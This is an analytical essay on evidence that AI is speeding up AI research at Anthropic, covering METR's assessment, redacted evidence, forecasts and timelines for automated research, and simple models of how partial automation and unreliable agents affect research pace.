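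Faster progress at Anthropic isn't necessarily due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

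Some reports overstated the scope of the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before, but METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

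### What Anthropic redacted

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't use it to check METR's judgement. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

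Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures. METR is more cautious, saying that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so anyone who extends the faster pace into 2027 cannot check that part of the analysis.

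### What people had expected

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the true factor is 1.8, he predicted only about a fifth to two-fifths of the extra progress. His forecast could still be right, because at the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast overall and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI's contribution would then be a factor of 1.24, which is within his range.

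Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. He says he wasn't surprised, partly because people inside the companies had been reporting much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic was estimating an acceleration it could already observe, not forecasting one a year ahead.

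Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that something company leaders expected within six months would typically have taken six to 18 months. Amodei's mistaken prediction about AI writing 90% of code fits that pattern.

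Todd's own forecasts are a useful check on trend extrapolation. In March 2025 he correctly predicted that the main drivers of progress, such as reinforcement learning and agent tools, would keep working. He also extrapolated the trend to estimate capabilities by the end of 2026, but those estimates turned out too low. He had underestimated the pace of progress, which determines when a given capability arrives.

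### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic had its own threshold for dangerously fast research. Naam describes it as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. This is unusually precise for a threshold about real work, but people who had seen the internal data disagreed about whether Anthropic had passed it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

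Nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2, and the measurement is far too rough to distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra went further and said it looked as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed.

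Earlier evidence was even weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and people's poor ability to judge such effects. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up.

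Chess forecasters could tell which day the champion lost, but testing a forecast about a threshold like Anthropic's first requires measurements good enough to date a crossing after it has happened.

### Dates for automated research

People are already using these trends to estimate when AI will reach a more distant threshold, the automation of AI research. In its most extreme form, which some call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

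| Source of the date | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal, announced in autumn 2025 | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 |
| Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| The same extrapolation | Research plausibly near full automation | End of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz's "naive extrapolation" | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly before November 2027 |
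| OpenAI's next goal | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

Only the first date has passed, and OpenAI says it met the goal. By its definition, an intern can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Extending the curves fitted to OpenAI's figures suggests that its agents would finish only about 14–20% of three-day tasks without help. Both statements can be true, since "can carry out" may mean "sometimes, with someone guiding it". OpenAI also chose the goal, did the work and decided when it had succeeded, so its reported success is weak evidence that such dates are predictable.

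The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has also kept updating its dates. Naam counts its recent updates among the forecasts of a takeoff fairly soon, and objects that they rest on the same benchmark horizons. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Naam is judging the scenario by how long a task agents can reliably do, while Mowshowitz is judging it by how much faster research is moving.

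Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating research tasks will produce a sudden change. He was responding to an Anthropic chart that divides the company's work by how far AI automates it. The most automated category, level 5, was still at 0%. He expects no phase change even if the share at level 4 approaches 100%, based on what has happened in programming. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

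Narayanan's reason is that people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. The disagreement depends on how much of the research that leaves to people. In a simple model, AI does its part instantly and people do the remaining share, h, at their old speed, so research moves at 1/h times its old pace. The pace doubles when h falls to 50% and reaches ten times the old pace when h falls to 10%. If people always have to do 20%, it can never exceed five times the old pace.

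If h keeps halving, the pace grows without limit, and the last few percent of automation affect it more than all the rest. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may become one too. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. An extrapolation to "near full automation" therefore depends on the work for which the trend provides the least information.

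### Faster research with unreliable agents

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes may seem hard to square with research moving at twice its old pace. The two figures come from different companies, but they could both be true of one. The break-even formula for coding agents shows why. If instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15% of the time a job would take by hand, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the job takes on average

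0.15 + (1 − 0.46) = 0.69

of its former time. Researchers would get through such jobs about 1.4 times as fast with an agent that fails more often than not. With the 79% success rate for checks on training runs, they would be almost three times as fast. With the 25% rate for complex inference code, they would gain only about 10%. The 15% is an assumption, but in general an agent can save a lot of time long before anyone would trust it unsupervised.

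Progress may also have sped up mainly on work that a computer can check, as Epoch AI suggested. METR's factor of two likewise applies to well-specified tasks. So the AECI could rise faster while agents' success at vague or open-ended work lagged further behind.

How far this delays a real-world threshold depends on whether the gap is growing. If the benchmark horizon doubles every B months and the gap between it and real work doubles every G months, the doubling time for real work, R, follows from

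1/R = 1/B − 1/G

If B is four months and the gap stays constant, R is also four months. OpenAI's 80% horizon would then grow from 12 minutes to a full working day in about 21 months, by the summer of 2028. If the gap doubles every eight months, R rises to eight months and the horizon reaches a full working day in the spring of 2030. If the gap grows as fast as the benchmark horizon, agents never reach a full working day. The internal figures from June to October cover too short a period to tell which of these cases is closest.
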